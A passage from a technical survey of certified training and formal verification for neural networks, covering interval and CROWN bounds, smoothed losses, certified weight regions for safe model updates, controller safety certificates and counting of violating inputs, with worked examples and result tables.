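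The problem must lie in the optimisation. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so on any given network it certifies every image that IBP does. The network trained with IBP would therefore score at least 86.8% if checked with hBox. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so it failed to find a better network that we know exists. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse.

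### Why tight bounds are hard to minimise

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. Consider relu(x + w) + 1, where x is between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, because the ReLU outputs 0 at x = −1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a flat line when w is just below 0, which gives the exact bound of 1, and with a line of slope 1 when w is just above 0, which gives a bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w increases past 0. The gradient just before the drop is zero, so it gives gradient descent no information about the drop. IBP's bound stays at 1 throughout.

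The other property is *sensitivity*, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The upper line over an unstable ReLU has slope u/(u − l), where l and u depend on the weights, and backward substitution multiplies and adds such fractions across layers. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the IBP bound is piecewise linear, while the CROWN and DeepZ bounds can be ratios of high-degree polynomials, with many places for gradient descent to get stuck. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the paper's formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. This is only an upper limit, but the measured bounds also fluctuated strongly.

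These properties fit the table, but other explanations might too. In a more controlled experiment, researchers loosened IBP by widening every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. They then made versions with smaller widenings, and so tighter bounds, but in these the amount of widening jumped as the interval's limits changed. With a widening of 1.5, the continuous version certified 77.3% of images. A version with few jumps did slightly better, at 79.6%, but versions with the most jumps fell to 11.3%, about the score of a classifier that gives every image the same answer. So a little discontinuity does no harm, but more can ruin training even when the bounds are tighter.

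Repairing the tight relaxations proved difficult. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified versions, but removing one defect often introduced another, and none beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

If rough losses cause the paradox, tight relaxations should outperform looser ones once the loss is smoothed. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. In the example above, this turns the sudden drop at w = 0 into a slope, so the gradient reflects the drop before w reaches 0.

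The exact average is too hard to compute, so it was estimated. The first method, PGPE, draws random changes to the weights, tries each in both directions, and infers a gradient from the differences in loss. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, and ε is the largest change allowed to each pixel. DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN.

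| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, the tight relaxation performs best in all four settings, as expected from the explanation. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse, because PGPE is a crude optimiser that explores only a few directions at a time. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, unlike the ordinary runs.

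A second method, RGS, gives a cleaner comparison because it keeps the ordinary training settings and averages the gradients from two randomly perturbed copies of the network. On a larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly was ahead of IBP, which reached only 45.36% on that network, so the paradox is common but does not always hold.

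Smoothing did not fix tight relaxations when the allowed changes were large. On the same architecture at ε = 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 25.25%, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Balauca and colleagues speculate that large changes make many more ReLUs unstable, which makes verification intractable unless training strongly restrains the network, as IBP does. If they are right, looseness is sometimes useful in itself. Starting from the IBP-trained network and continuing with smoothed DeepPoly gave 29.25%, only 0.13 percentage points more than IBP alone.

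Computation is also a serious obstacle. Some PGPE runs took more than a week on eight graphics cards for networks with fewer than 7,000 parameters. RGS is up to 40 times faster, but computing DeepPoly bounds at every training step was still infeasible for the 17-million-parameter network that the leading methods use.

### Losses that are not bounds

Those leading methods keep IBP but weaken its pressure on the weights, and they give up soundness during training to do so. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, describe several of them:

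- SABR runs an attack to find a nearly worst input, then applies IBP only to a small box near that input.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss.
- TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest, so that the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel.

On the centred square of half-width 0.4 in the worked example, the true maximum is 0.8 and IBP gives 1.6. If the attack finds the worst input, (0.4, 0), SABR gives 1.0 using a box of half-width 0.1 that contains this point and stays inside the square. Applying the MTL-IBP formula directly to the outputs, with a weight of 1/4 on IBP, also gives 1.0. Both values are much closer to the true maximum than IBP's. But if the attack stops at (0, 0.4), where the output is only 0.4, SABR gives 0.5 and the MTL-IBP average is 0.7. Both are below the true maximum, so neither can serve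 as a safety bound.

Training against a loose or unsound surrogate does not weaken the final claim, because the proof uses none of the surrogate's numbers. After training, Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB, a complete branch-and-bound verifier, on each finished network. Its proof depends only on the final weights, the image and ε, so it is valid however the weights were chosen. If the training loss was misleading, the verifier finds a violation or runs out of time, and the image doesn't count as certified.

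### What the trained networks achieve

Earlier papers used different verifiers and training schedules, so Mao and colleagues retrained every method under the same conditions. These are their results on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reaches 91.27% standard accuracy (the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly).

| Training method | Standard accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 2/255 | Standard accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
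|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | 78.71% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

The first row shows why these methods need IBP. The adversarially trained network resisted attacks on 72.41% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried, even with 1,000 seconds for each. That network may be the most robust in the table, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time. A surrogate for certified training therefore has to make the network verifiable as well as robust.

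MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was over 8 points higher than IBP's at the smaller ε, but only 0.13 points higher at the larger one. MTL-IBP also left more images undecided. At ε = 2/255, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack was 0.11 points for IBP and 3.28 for MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues found that, at small ε, IBP's bounds were loosest on the networks with the highest certified accuracy. The best training surrogate would therefore have been a poor final verifier for the networks it helped produce.

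Even these comparisons depend on how each method balances standard and certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared whole ranges of trade-offs instead of one setting per method. Better tuning often improved on the published results, and recent progress looked smaller than the original papers had claimed, especially at larger ε. SABR generally did best when standard accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy mattered most. The tuning also relied on a proxy, since they chose settings with a fast incomplete verifier and used a complete one only for the reported figures.

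*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which moves even further from a formal bound. It replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a penalty for differing from a second network, the teacher. The teacher has been adversarially trained, and the new network learns to match its outputs on attacked images to the teacher's outputs on clean ones. This penalty is not a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the combined loss is not an upper bound, but the paper still reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks. Under the same setup, matching the teacher's output scores gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching its internal features.

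A surrogate can generally be wrong during the search for a network as long as the final check does not depend on it. That check must be sound and cover the exact weights the developer will use, so any later fine-tuning or rounding of the weights requires a new check. Under those conditions, a bad surrogate wastes computing time but cannot produce a false proof. Even if a developer trains a thousand networks and only one passes, the proof for that network is still valid. Certified accuracy needs more care because it is also a statistic about a set of test images. If the developer picks the best of a thousand networks by their scores on those images, the winning score may overstate the network's certified accuracy on new images.

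### Training controllers and safety certificates

When a network controls a vehicle, a verifier can bound where the vehicle might be after each step. The bounds for one step become the starting region for the next, so looseness accumulates and the bounds may eventually overlap an obstacle that the vehicle never touches. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) therefore includes CROWN's bounds in the training loss, which rewards reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles, and penalises the volume of the bounds.

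Two controllers trained for a simulated unicycle, one with a volume penalty of 4 and the other with 0.05, drove almost identically, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter for the first. In another experiment, a penalty on changes between successive bounds produced a controller whose bounds at step 23 lay entirely within those at step 22. This proves that the vehicle, once inside the step-22 region, never leaves it. The proof depends on a separate containment check, because the training loss, which had levelled off at 1,293, doesn't establish safety. As Chaudhury and colleagues note, penalties in a loss don't guarantee that the result meets the specification.

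*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) separates the search from the proof more sharply. A Hamilton–Jacobi certificate is a function V that marks a region of states, those with V ≤ 0, where a system can remain safe forever. The verifier must prove that every state in the region satisfies the safety constraint and that the next state is also in the region. An earlier method used PGD to look for violations, retrained V on them, and called an exact verifier when PGD found no more. PGD searches locally, so it could miss violations elsewhere and trigger a computationally intensive verifier call too early.

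The new method looks for whole regions of violations. It samples states, labels those that break either condition, and trains a collection of decision trees to divide the state space into boxes. It aims to have the boxes marked unsafe cover a chosen share of the violations, such as 95%, with high confidence. It then draws states from these boxes and tests each one before using it for training, so a box that is too large only wastes samples. If the boxes miss a violation, the exact verifier must still rule it out before certifying V.

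The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over three runs. The researchers estimated the share of feasible states by simulating 100 steps from each of 100,000 random states, so this percentage is approximate, even though the certified region is proved.

| System | Feasible states certified, PGD | Feasible states certified, enumeration | Total time, PGD | Total time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
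| Pendulum | 96.94% | 97.39% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.26% | 94.59% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart and pole | 45.94% | 45.02% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.02% | 69.87% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |
| RoboRacer (model car) | none | 61.62% | timed out | 1,729 s |

Enumeration was faster on every system, although the PGD times for the unicycle and robot arm varied by more than their averages. The certified region grew most clearly on the robot arm, which has six state variables. It shrank slightly on the cart and pole. That loss is within the variation between runs, but Clement and colleagues attribute it to boxes fitting the curved edge of the unsafe region poorly. When they replaced the boxes with uniform random samples, training on the robot arm produced no verified certificate in 5,000 iterations, while enumeration produced one in about 2,100.

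Even large errors in the boxes don't affect the guarantee, but errors in another surrogate used by the same method can. The verifier checks V against a neural network that approximates how the system moves under a backup controller, and the safety proof assumes that this approximation is exact throughout the certified region. Training and verification use the same approximation, so verification cannot detect its errors. Clement and colleagues suggest verifying with an extra margin to allow for them.

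They also tested the model car's certificate in a physics simulation with steering delays and disturbances. A safety filter let the main controller act as long as the predicted next state stayed in the certified region, and switched to the backup or braked if it didn't. The main controller alone crashed in all five runs, the backup alone crashed in four, and the filtered system crashed in none. This is encouraging, but even if the runs were independent, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the filtered system's crash rate is below about 45%.

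## How is a certified region enlarged when its largest extent cannot be found?

A proof covers only the exact weights the verifier checked, so every update requires a new proof, which takes time and may be impossible without the original data. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated checks by certifying a whole region of weights in advance. The developer can then train on any data with any algorithm, as long as the weights end up inside the region. A larger region leaves more room to learn something new, so the goal is to make the region as large as possible.

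### The largest region of safe weights

Let θ be the network's weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) be a score for how badly the network handles an input x whose correct label is y. The specification is that the average of φ over the whole distribution of examples is at most δ. In the paper's experiments, this average is the error rate.

A *locally invariant domain* (LID) is a connected set of weight settings that includes the trained weights and in which every setting meets the specification. If the trained weights meet the specification, they form an LID on their own, but it permits no updates. The *maximal LID* is the largest one by some chosen measure, such as volume.

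*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026), a paper on proving what an edit does to a network's behaviour, points out that a union of certified regions is itself certified. If regions can have any shape, the largest certified region is therefore the safe set, meaning all points where the property holds. The maximal LID is the connected piece of the safe set that contains the trained weights, because the union of connected sets that all contain those weights is also connected.

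The largest safe set is hard to compute because the space has one dimension for every weight and the set's boundary can have any shape. An optimiser needs a finite list of numbers to adjust, and an arbitrary connected set has no such list. Even when we can write down a candidate set, checking it means finding the worst model it contains, and verification problems of this kind take exponential time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore replace four parts of the problem with easier ones.

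### Boxes and interval bounds on weights

The first replacement restricts the region to a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, so the region for a network with p weights can be described with only 2p numbers. The developer can also bring any proposed update back inside the box by clipping each weight to its limits. If the network learns several tasks in turn, the intersection of their boxes is another box, and every model in it meets all the specifications.

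The second replacement uses IBP to bound the worst model in the box. When IBP verifies a region of inputs, the weights are known and the input is uncertain. Here the input is a known example and the weights are uncertain, so from the second layer on, both factors in each product are uncertain. If one number is within p of a and another is within q of b, their product is within

|a|q + |b|p + pq

of ab. Applying this rule through the whole network takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

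The worked example has six weights, each equal to 1 or −1. Four are in the first layer, and the other two add up the ReLU outputs. At the input (0.4, 0), the output y is 0.8. If each weight can change by up to w, each ReLU outputs at most 0.4(1 + w). The second layer multiplies each of these outputs by at most 1 + w and adds them, so y is at most 0.8(1 + w)², which stays within the limit of 1 for w up to 0.118. The bound is exact here because one setting of the weights reaches it.

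Each extra layer would contribute another factor of 1 + w, and IBP's compounding error affects the weights in early layers most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep network the box may become so narrow in the early layers that their weights are effectively frozen, while those in the last layers can still change somewhat.

IBP's bound is looser still because it finds the worst weights separately for each example. Consider a classifier that answers "positive" if x > b, with a trained threshold of b = 0. It has two test examples, a positive one at x = 0.1 and a negative one at x = −0.1. If b can range from −0.2 to 0.2, b = 0.15 misclassifies the positive example and b = −0.15 misclassifies the negative one, so IBP's lower bound on accuracy is 0%. But no single value of b misclassifies both, so the true worst-case accuracy is 50%.

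### Soft accuracy and a finite sample

Accuracy changes in jumps as the weights change, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based optimiser cannot use it. The third replacement is *soft accuracy*, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Soft accuracy can underestimate or overestimate accuracy. If a two-class network assigns 0.51 to the correct class every time, its accuracy is 100% but its soft accuracy is 51%. If it assigns 0.99 on 60% of the examples and 0.49 on the rest, its accuracy is 60% but its soft accuracy is 79%.

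The fourth replacement is an average over n sampled examples instead of the whole distribution. Let T(α) be the box with limits α, |T(α)| its size, and φ_IBP the IBP bound on the score for one example. The problem is now to

maximise |T(α)| subject to (1/n) Σ φ_IBP(T(α), x_i, y_i) ≤ δ

If a box satisfies this constraint with the true error rate instead of the soft one, it is an inner approximation of the set of weights that are safe on the sample.

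### Growing the box

The optimiser combines the size and the constraint into one function, called the *Lagrangian*:

L(α, λ) = |T(α)| + λ(δ − (1/n) Σ φ_IBP(T(α), x_i, y_i))

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as a price on violating the constraint. The method looks for the α that makes L large while λ makes it small, and alternates between two steps with step sizes η_d and η_p:

λ ← max(0, λ − η_d · ∂L/∂λ)

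α ← α + η_p · ∂L/∂α

The paper prints both steps with the opposite signs, which is the convention for minimisation problems. The derivative ∂L/∂λ is the slack in the constraint. While the slack is positive, λ falls and the box grows. If the bound exceeds δ, the slack is negative, so λ rises until the penalty for violating the constraint outweighs the gain in size and the box shrinks. An extra projection keeps the trained weights inside the box.

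This search finds only a local optimum, and its last step may violate the constraint slightly. The method therefore finishes with a separate certificate based on true accuracy. For each example, IBP gives a lower limit on the correct class's score and an upper limit on every other class's score. The example counts as correct only if the lower limit is above all the upper limits. The share of examples counted as correct is a lower bound on the sample accuracy of every model in the box, and errors in soft accuracy do not affect this bound.

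Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save boxes at intervals during the search and certify each one, partly because the largest boxes were not the most useful for later learning. They then clip each update to the nearest saved box, or to the one that gives the lowest loss on the new task.

### Results on images and text

The experiments concern *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and the network learns them in sequence. The network has two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and the box covers all three layers.

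The main comparisons are with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and InterContiNet (ICN), which starts with a large box of weights and shrinks it until the accuracy is high enough. Unlike EWC, ICN gives a guarantee, but it doesn't search for the largest box, and its intervals tend to collapse.

Across 100 runs, every method designed to prevent forgetting did well when the network was given the current task's identity. Accuracy fell as tasks accumulated when the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far, or had to label digits as odd or even without being given the task. LID was competitive with the other methods in both cases, and it retained the first task better in the odd-or-even version. When LID recomputed its boxes using 15,000 stored examples from earlier tasks, it beat A-GEM, which also uses stored examples,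 in the hardest version.

Split-CIFAR applies the same idea to photographs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image classifier on the first task, then froze all but the final layers, so the certificates cover changes to those layers only. When the task was to tell animals from non-animals, the method was consistently more accurate than its rivals. But its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy its rivals achieved without a guarantee, as expected when comparing a worst case with an observed result.

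The language experiments are narrower still. Five fixed embedding models, from OpenAI and other developers, turned each text into a vector, and only a linear layer on top was trained to detect hate speech. The box gave non-trivial guarantees of minimum accuracy on the first dataset, Jigsaw, while training the layer on each of five other datasets. Accuracy on the new dataset was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint, but some combinations matched or beat the baseline. A second test moved a sentiment classifier from English to other languages, and for three of the embedding models the results were comparable to EWC's.

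A single linear layer is the easiest case for IBP. The input vector is fixed, and each score depends on its own set of weights, so the interval for every score is exact. The bound is loose only because it averages separate worst cases. Success here is therefore weak evidence that IBP would work for boxes that cover a whole language model. The paper suggests that a publisher could use LIDs to preserve a model's alignment while customers fine-tune it, but the experiments never change or certify the language models' own weights.

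On two Split-MNIST tasks, the method took 43.18 seconds in total, compared with 70.09 for ICN and 16.08 for ordinary training with no protection. Finding the LID took 12.92 seconds, a quarter of the time ICN needed for its equivalent step. This accounts for less than half of the 27-second gap from ordinary training, although the paper attributes most of the overhead to it. The rest must come from training, which includes clipping the weights after each step.

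### Does the sample support the guarantee?

The final certificate concerns n sampled examples, while the specification concerns the whole distribution. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality. For an error rate and a confidence of 1 − β, the margin is

√(ln(1/β)/(2n))

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039, so a box must achieve 93.9% accuracy on the sample to guarantee 90% accuracy. The paper also offers Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a margin of up to 0.071.

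The hate-speech experiments need a larger margin because they constrain *macro-accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts, so the rarer class contributes most of the uncertainty. If 100 of the 1,000 texts are hateful, the margin rises to 0.065.

A harder problem is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to one fixed quantity, but a box contains infinitely many models and the developer picks one later. Some model in the box might do well on the sample by luck and badly elsewhere. The paper states the inequality for a single updated model, and that alone does not rule this out.

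The IBP certificate can be used to bound the true error of every model in a fixed box at once. Each example is marked 1 if IBP cannot rule out a mistake by some model in the box, and 0 if it can. The marks of randomly drawn examples are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. No model in the box can have a true error rate above the expected mark, so one use of the inequality covers the entire box. This argument depends on treating each example separately, which also made the bound looser. The error of the worst single model on the sample is not an average of independent marks, because the choice of that model depends on the whole sample.

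The argument also requires the developer to fix the box before drawing the sample. The paper's text describes a sample held out during training, but its pseudocode draws one sample per task, trains the network on it and then computes the box from the same sample. The optimiser expands the box until these examples start to fail. The results on them are therefore likely to look too good, just as accuracy on training data does, and the 0.039 margin is no longer proven.

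The developer can easily repair this by finishing the box, drawing 1,000 new examples and running the IBP certificate on them once. If several boxes stay in use, their certificates must all hold together, so the 5% chance of error has to be divided among them. The Split-MNIST settings save a box every 20 steps out of 200, and dividing the error among these roughly ten boxes raises the margin to 0.051. The Split-CIFAR settings produce about a hundred boxes, which raises it to 0.062. Sample size matters more, because the method uses only 200 examples per task when it recomputes a box from stored data, and the margin for a single box is then 0.087 even if the examples are fresh.

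### SafeAdapt and the soft safety score

A developer can avoid the sampling problem if there are few enough cases to list. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies LIDs to reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy chooses an action in each state of its environment. The user supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. If there are finitely many states and actions, a program can list every *safety-critical state*, which is a state with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions in each.

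The specification requires the policy to choose a safe action in every safety-critical state. This guarantee holds whichever states the policy visits, so it requires no sampling and has no confidence level. It assumes that the rule is right, that every safety-critical state has a safe action, and that the policy always takes its most probable action.

"The most probable action is safe" is another condition that changes in jumps, so SafeAdapt uses a soft score. In each state, the score is the total probability of the safe actions, and the policy's overall score is its lowest score in any safety-critical state. SafeAdapt then looks for a box with half-widths α_i around the trained weights:

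maximise Σ log α_i subject to: every policy in the box scores above M/(1 + M)

Here M is the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state. IBP gives a lower bound on the score, and the search uses the same alternating updates as before.

To see why the threshold is high enough, suppose a state has m safe actions whose total probability is above m/(1 + m).

1. The average probability of a safe action is above 1/(1 + m), so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(1 + m).
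2. The unsafe actions share what is left, which is less than 1/(1 + m), so each of them has a probability below 1/(1 + m).
3. The most probable action is therefore safe.

Since m/(1 + m) increases with m, a score above M/(1 + M) is enough in every state.

A score below the threshold doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues give the example of a state with one safe action at probability 0.25 and four unsafe actions at 0.1875 each. The score of 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.5, but the policy takes the safe action. The paper's main proposition includes the claim that such a policy is unsafe, which this example disproves. With K actions, of which m are safe, only a score below 1/(1 + K − m) proves that the most probable action is unsafe.

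Between those two limits, raising the score can make a policy worse, because the score is the total probability of the safe actions, while the policy takes the most probable action. Suppose two actions are safe and a third is unsafe, so the threshold is 2/3. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the score is 0.60 and the policy acts safely. With 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the score rises to 0.61, but the policy takes the unsafe action.

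Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes, whose positions change between the old task and the new one. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples on a 5 × 5 grid and avoids poisoned ones, whose positions also change. The table shows averages over ten runs after training on the new task, with an unconstrained policy and one trained with EWC for comparison.

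| Environment and method | Critical states safe, old task | Episodes safe, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
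| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, the unconstrained policy was still safe in 88% of the critical states, but it fell into a hole in nine runs out of ten because its path crossed the remaining 12%. SafeAdapt prevented these falls with no loss of performance on the new task. However, the policy's input identifies the current task, which makes it easier to learn new behaviour without disturbing the old.

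In Poisoned Apple, where the input doesn't identify the task, SafeAdapt preserved safety but not performance. The reward on the old task fell from 1.96 before the update to 0.91 afterwards, the same as for the unconstrained policy. The guarantee covers only avoiding unsafe actions, so a policy can satisfy it and still forget how to collect apples.

The box doesn't necessarily contain a good policy for the new task either. On an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt succeeded at the new task in 88% of runs, while the unconstrained policy always succeeded. But the unconstrained policy was safe in only 49% of the old task's critical states, so the constraint still did much to preserve safety on the old task.

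### Sums of widths and sums of logs

The definition of a maximal LID does not specify how to measure size, and the choice can change the result. SafeAdapt maximises the sum of the logs of a box's widths, which is equivalent to maximising its volume, since volume is the product of the widths. Maximising the sum of the widths instead can favour a box with zero volume.

The worked example shows this with regions of inputs instead of weights. Each region is a box centred at the origin with half-width a in x1 and b in x2. IBP bounds each ReLU by a + b, so it bounds y by 2(a + b) and can certify the specification y ≤ 1 only when a + b ≤ 1/2. All three boxes below have a + b = 1/2.

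| a | b | Sum of widths | log a + log b | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | −∞ | 0 |
| 3/8 | 1/8 | 1 | −3.06 | 3/16 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | −2.77 | 1/4 |

The sum of widths is the same for the square and a line segment. Maximizing the sum of logs gives the square, because for a fixed a + b the product ab is largest when a = b. The tie also occurs with an exact verifier, so IBP does not cause it. An exact verifier allows any a up to 1/2 with a + b ≤ 1, and the sum of widths is then 2 both for the square of half-width 1/2 and for the vertical segment through the origin.

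In a real network, some weights affect the output more than others, so the tie breaks and the wrong box has the largest sum of widths. Suppose the constraint were 2a + b ≤ 1/2. The sum of widths would be largest at a = 0 and b = 1/2, with x1 fixed. The sum of logs would be largest at a = 1/8 and b = 1/4, where each width uses half of the allowance. In a box of weights, a width of zero means that the developer cannot change that weight. The sum of logs prevents this because its gradient, 1/α_i, becomes very large as a width approaches zero.

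### Growing a region of attraction

In control engineering, a system's *domain of attraction* is the set of starting states from which it is certain to settle into a chosen target set, such as a resting position. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, also require the system to obey safety constraints on the way, under any disturbance within known limits. The exact domain generally cannot be found, so they certify an inner approximation and enlarge it.

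Their method needs a *Lyapunov function* ν, which assigns a number to every state and should fall as the system approaches its target. The region consists of all states with ν ≤ c, which engineers call a *level set*. Suppose a small level set, with c = c1, already has a proof. To enlarge it to c = c2, a verifier checks every state in the band where ν is between c1 and c2, under every allowed disturbance. It must prove that:

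- the state obeys the safety constraints;
- the next state has a value of ν lower by at least a fixed positive amount;
- the next state stays inside the part of the state space under examination.

If all three hold, a system that starts in the band cannot leave the larger set, because ν only falls. It falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, so the system must enter the smaller set after a finite number of steps. The earlier proof applies from there, so the verifier never has to re-examine the smaller set. Finding a first set to enlarge can be difficult. Standard methods exist for many systems with a single resting state, but Serry and colleagues describe the general case as an open problem.

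The developer can choose c2 by bisection, because if the conditions hold on a band, they also hold on any narrower band that starts at c1. Uddin and colleagues analyse the same kind of search for a box of inputs that grows equally on every side. With an exact solver, the search takes at most 2 + ⌈log₂(R/τ)⌉ checks to locate the largest safe growth to within τ, where R is the size of the range searched.

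Uddin and colleagues treat a check that times out as a failure. The last size that passed is still proven safe, but a larger one might be safe too. A successful attack puts an upper bound on the safe size. On a small transformer, they used CROWN to prove that an edit kept a skill disabled for changes of up to 0.0091 in the input embeddings. Their attack first revived the skill at 0.03, so the true limit lies between the two.

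Bisection also ranks regions exactly by volume without computing any volumes. The level sets of one function are nested, so the region for a higher c always contains the region for a lower one. Values of c cannot be used to compare regions from different functions. For example, multiplying ν by 10 multiplies every level by 10 but leaves the regions unchanged.

A simple system shows the difference. Its state is two numbers, x1 and x2, and each step replaces both with their cubes. Numbers between −1 and 1 shrink towards zero, so the exact domain of attraction is the square where both numbers are in that range, which has an area of 4. For each of the following functions, the level set can be certified for every c less than 1 and for no c greater than 1.

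| Function ν | Shape of the region | Area as c approaches 1 | Share of the true domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1² + 4·x2² | ellipse | 1.57 | 39% |
| x1² + x2² | disc | 3.14 | 79% |
| The larger of \|x1\| and \|x2\| | square | 4 | 100% |

Bisection returns the best region in each family, with a level just under 1 in all three cases. The ellipse misses more than half of the domain, but this cannot be inferred from its level. A tighter verifier would not help, as with the largest centred square in the worked example.

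Many traditional methods fix the region's shape in advance, often as an ellipse. Serry and colleagues instead train a neural network to approximate a function that is below 1 exactly on the true domain of attraction, so a good approximation has level sets of nearly the right shape. They estimate the function's values from a finite number of simulated steps with random disturbances. As with other training surrogates, errors in these estimates may reduce the level that passes the check but cannot invalidate the region. Comparing two such functions still requires the volumes of their regions, and the volume of a neural network's level set usually has no formula and must be estimated from samples.

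## How can the safe share of an input space be counted or estimated?

When two networks both violate a specification, a yes/no verdict doesn't show which one violates it on a larger share of inputs. Multiplying the output of the worked example by 0.6 while keeping the limit at 1 reduces the violation rate from 31% to 9%, but the verifier still finds a counterexample. Real systems have the same problem. Marzari and colleagues note that 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate property φ2, which concerns a distant and much slower intruding aircraft.

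Developers can use a count to rank such networks, estimate how often they fail on random inputs, and check whether further training helps. A map of the violating inputs is more useful, because developers can block those inputs at run time or train on them, as Clement and colleagues do.

### Uniform sampling

The simplest estimate is the fraction of safe inputs in a uniform random sample. If the true safe share is p, the standard error with n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the worked example p is 11/16, or 0.6875, so 1,000 samples give a standard error of 0.0147. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.03, of the true share. For the same sample size and 95% probability, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.043, because it has to hold for every p and does not rely on the normal approximation.

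This takes very little time, but it doesn't show where the violations are, and there is always some chance of a larger error. A verifier can help with both problems.

### Exact counting by splitting

The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues calls a complete verifier up to twice on each box of inputs. The first call looks for a violation. If there is none, the whole box is safe. Otherwise, a second call looks for a safe input, and if there is none, the whole box is unsafe. If the box contains both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the unsafe boxes.

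In the worked example, five cuts are enough to produce these results (edges have no area, so the table ignores them):

| Part of the input square | Share of the square | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 below 0 | 50% | all safe |
| x1 above 1/2 | 25% | all unsafe |
| x1 from 0 to 1/2, x2 from −1/2 to 1/2 | 12.5% | all safe |
| x1 from 0 to 1/2, x2 above 1/2 or below −1/2 | 12.5% | mixed |

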